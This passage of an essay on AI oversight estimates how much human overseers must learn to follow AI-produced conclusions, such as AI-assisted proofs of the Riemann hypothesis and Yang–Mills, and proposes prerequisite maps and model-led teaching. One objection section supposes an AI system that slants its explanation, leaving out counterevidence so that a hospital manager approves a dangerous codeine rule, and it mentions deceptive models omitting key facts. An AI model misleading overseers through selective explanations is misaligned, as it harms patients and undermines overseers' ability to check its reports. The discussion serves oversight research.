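Neither result was well understood when the checks finished. On the day of the certification, Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo had a 164-page draft guide to the Riemann proof, written with the help of three AI systems, and a day later it had grown to 265 pages. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes the guide as a work in progress. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen further hypotheses, but it proves none of them outright. A reader who mastered all 265 pages would therefore still have to rely on the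 computer for the central step.

Others expected the work to take much longer. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) collects several early reactions. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought extracting the ideas would take years, and Konstantin Kakaes of *Quanta Magazine* predicted that mathematicians would probably accept the proof before anyone understood it. The full written argument is about 60,000 pages long, according to *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026). Alpöge first gave a figure of over 250,000 pages, but later called it a joke.

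The Yang–Mills proof was in a similar position. In mid-November, the Russian news report *Нейросеть OpenAI поставила физиков в тупик* (Antipov, 2026) said that nobody could fully work it out. Two weeks later, when the committee reported that the first submission had passed its tests, it was still planning meetings to help physicists understand the result.

We can't use these cases to test the estimate of 139 hours, which is about a month of full-time study, because only a week or so had passed. They do show that the estimate leaves out some of the work. It assumes that someone has already divided the argument into items and explained them in writing. For a new proof, experts first have to do that themselves.

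It is also hard to decide what should count as an item. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide that appeared within days, divides the proof into 14 components and maps 107 declarations. Rubinstein's check covered all 1,484,729 declarations on which the theorems depend. At 28 minutes per item, the 14 components would take six and a half hours and the full set of declarations about 690,000 hours. The first figure is far too low because a component may contain years of graduate study, and the second is far too high because most declarations are small steps that a mathematician would never need to learn separately.

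The distance can shrink after the proof appears. On 25 November, Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, released a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Rubinstein and his collaborators finished checking this compact edition the next day. A longer edition, meant to be readable, has 300,000 lines. A shorter proof doesn't always have fewer ideas, but an overseer who can wait for a simplification may have much less to learn than one who starts at once.

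A written explanation may also describe a different argument from the one the computer checked. Torres summarises a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow doesn't match the written one. An overseer who learned every item in the written version would have understood an argument that nobody had checked.

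### An AI system that tracks what its user knows

An overseer could ask the AI system for an explanation instead of waiting for experts to write one. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that language models should actively teach people about the models themselves and about what the models know. The paper is by a group at Google DeepMind that includes Been Kim, who also worked on the AlphaZero study.

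The proposal has three requirements. The model must take the initiative, for example by offering a clarification before the user asks. The explanation must take place over a conversation of many turns. The model must also keep a record of what the user knows and where they are confused, while the user develops an understanding of how the model works. The record can be as simple as a note that the user has never heard of gravitational waves, or as detailed as an explicit graph of what they have understood so far.

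The model would then teach just beyond the user's current knowledge. Kim and colleagues take this idea from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, whose zone of proximal development is the set of tasks a learner can't yet do alone but can do with guidance. The outer fringe in knowledge space theory is similar but more exact, because it contains the items for which a person has every prerequisite, and a computer can list them from a map.

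Kim and colleagues imagine a version of AlphaZero that can talk. It finds out that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play. It then invents the word "super_chess_37" for a concept that has no human name, and sets puzzles that introduce the concept gradually. The player can also ask it questions. The grandmasters in the original study saw only AlphaZero's moves, without this help.

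The example is hypothetical, and Kim and colleagues don't claim to have shown that such teaching works. They expect it to be hard to evaluate. Each user's answers shape the rest of the conversation, so two people may receive different explanations, and researchers would struggle to repeat a session or isolate the effect of one change. The trials of AI tutors suggest simply testing whether the overseer can answer new questions without the model. The model would probably also teach better with a map of the prerequisites, since Steiner and Hochweber's models chose the right next items far more reliably when they could see the prerequisites.

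### Objections to using the maps for oversight

#### New concepts are not on any map

A prerequisite graph built from textbooks and papers can't contain an idea that an AI system has just discovered. If the conclusion depends on several such ideas, a count of its prerequisites based on that graph will be too low.

But a new idea may rest mostly on old ones. Zador notes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that the proof seems so far to have required no new branch of mathematics, though many people had expected one. Zador is not a mathematician, but the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, whom Torres quotes through *Quanta*, similarly said that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. If so, existing maps could cover much of the distance, though hardly anyone has learned all the mathematics involved.

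Researchers can also link a new concept to familiar ones. Schut and colleagues drew a graph connecting AlphaZero's concepts with ones people had already labelled. The concept the grandmaster seemed to learn had strong links to gaining space and recapturing pieces. The links reflect how strongly the concepts are related and how often they occur together, so researchers can use them to look for possible prerequisites but not to establish any.

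Whoever builds the prerequisite graph can add the new concept with its most likely prerequisites and teach it to a few people who have mastered them. If none of them learn it, the graph is probably missing a prerequisite. Until someone has run this test, the overseer should treat the count of prerequisites as a minimum.

#### The system under review may draw a wrong or slanted map

An AI system that explains its own conclusion also chooses which items the overseer learns. Suppose a system recommends that the hospital keep giving codeine to children, and the map it draws for the manager covers the conversion into morphine, the enzyme and the usual dose, but not the extra gene copies. The manager could master every item on the map, follow the whole argument and still approve a dangerous rule.

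Testing the manager on the map wouldn't reveal this. Missing prerequisites eventually show up because people get stuck, but nobody needs to know about the gene copies to follow an argument that omits them. Explanatory distance measures what a person must learn to follow a conclusion, and an overseer may have to learn more than that to see why the conclusion is wrong.

The hospital could ask a pharmacist, or an unrelated AI system, to list the facts that would count against the recommendation and add them to the manager's map. Five extra items would add a little over two hours at the middle rate, a small burden compared with approving the wrong rule. Outside critics can also work quickly. On the day Alpöge released the Riemann proof, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page human-written proof of the same result. According to Torres, an expert had been reading it for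 months, yet within about eight hours of the posting several people had used AI models to find problems in it. An overseer given such a list would still have to check whether each reported problem was real, but would know where to look.

Kim and colleagues accept that their proposal depends on a cooperative model. They think methods that examine a model's internals directly may be better suited to high-stakes uses, where a deceptive model could leave out something important. They also suggest combining the two approaches by altering parts of a model while asking it to explain what has changed. A deceptive model would then have to keep its explanations consistent with what the researchers could observe. This is also only a proposal, and it would require access to the model's internals, which a hospital doesn't have.

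#### An overseer may not need to master the conclusion

People often approve things they don't fully understand, sometimes with very good reason. In the case of the Riemann proof, mathematicians could be confident in the result within a day, although none of them could explain the argument.

If a computer has checked the proof, the distance formula still applies, but the overseer's goal is now to understand the statement and what the check covers. If this takes ten items, the overseer would need under five hours at the middle rate and would not have to learn the number theory inside the proof. Even this can require a lot of knowledge. For the Yang–Mills result, five leading experts needed weeks to establish that the formal statement was the right one.

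Most conclusions can't be checked by a program. No program can certify that a hospital should stop using codeine, for example, so somebody has to judge the reasons. If the hospital's manager relies on a pharmacist to judge them, the pharmacist becomes the overseer for that part of the decision, and the hospital should estimate the pharmacist's distance to the conclusion instead of the manager's.

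#### Some ideas replace earlier ones

Knowledge space theory assumes that people add items to what they know and never have to give any up. But learning a better theory of a subject may require giving up items learned from the old one. An expert in the old theory might then need more time than the prerequisite graph suggests, because every item on it looks familiar to them.

The grandmasters showed signs of this. In the third phase, they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but chose a different one. Schut and colleagues suspect that the grandmasters had learned the concept but trusted the strategies they already knew. Human players learn early to control the centre, develop their pieces and bring the king to safety, and these rules influence which plans they consider. AlphaZero learned without these rules and breaks them when doing so is better in a given position.

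One could extend the map to cover this by keeping the old rule as one item and adding another for recognising when the rule fails. Learning the second item requires both the rule and the new idea. This fits the chess examples well, because bringing the king to safety is still good advice in most games. It fits less well when the old theory is false, and a count of items to learn leaves out the effort of abandoning one.

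A grandmaster who chose a different move may also have understood AlphaZero's idea but doubted that it worked in that position. The study would have counted this as a wrong answer, but an overseer who understands a recommendation and still disagrees with it may be doing the job properly. To distinguish disagreement from a failure to understand, one could ask the overseer to explain the system's reasoning before making a decision. If the explanation is correct and the overseer still disagrees, more lessons on the same items are unlikely to help, and the next step is to examine the overseer's reason for disagreeing.
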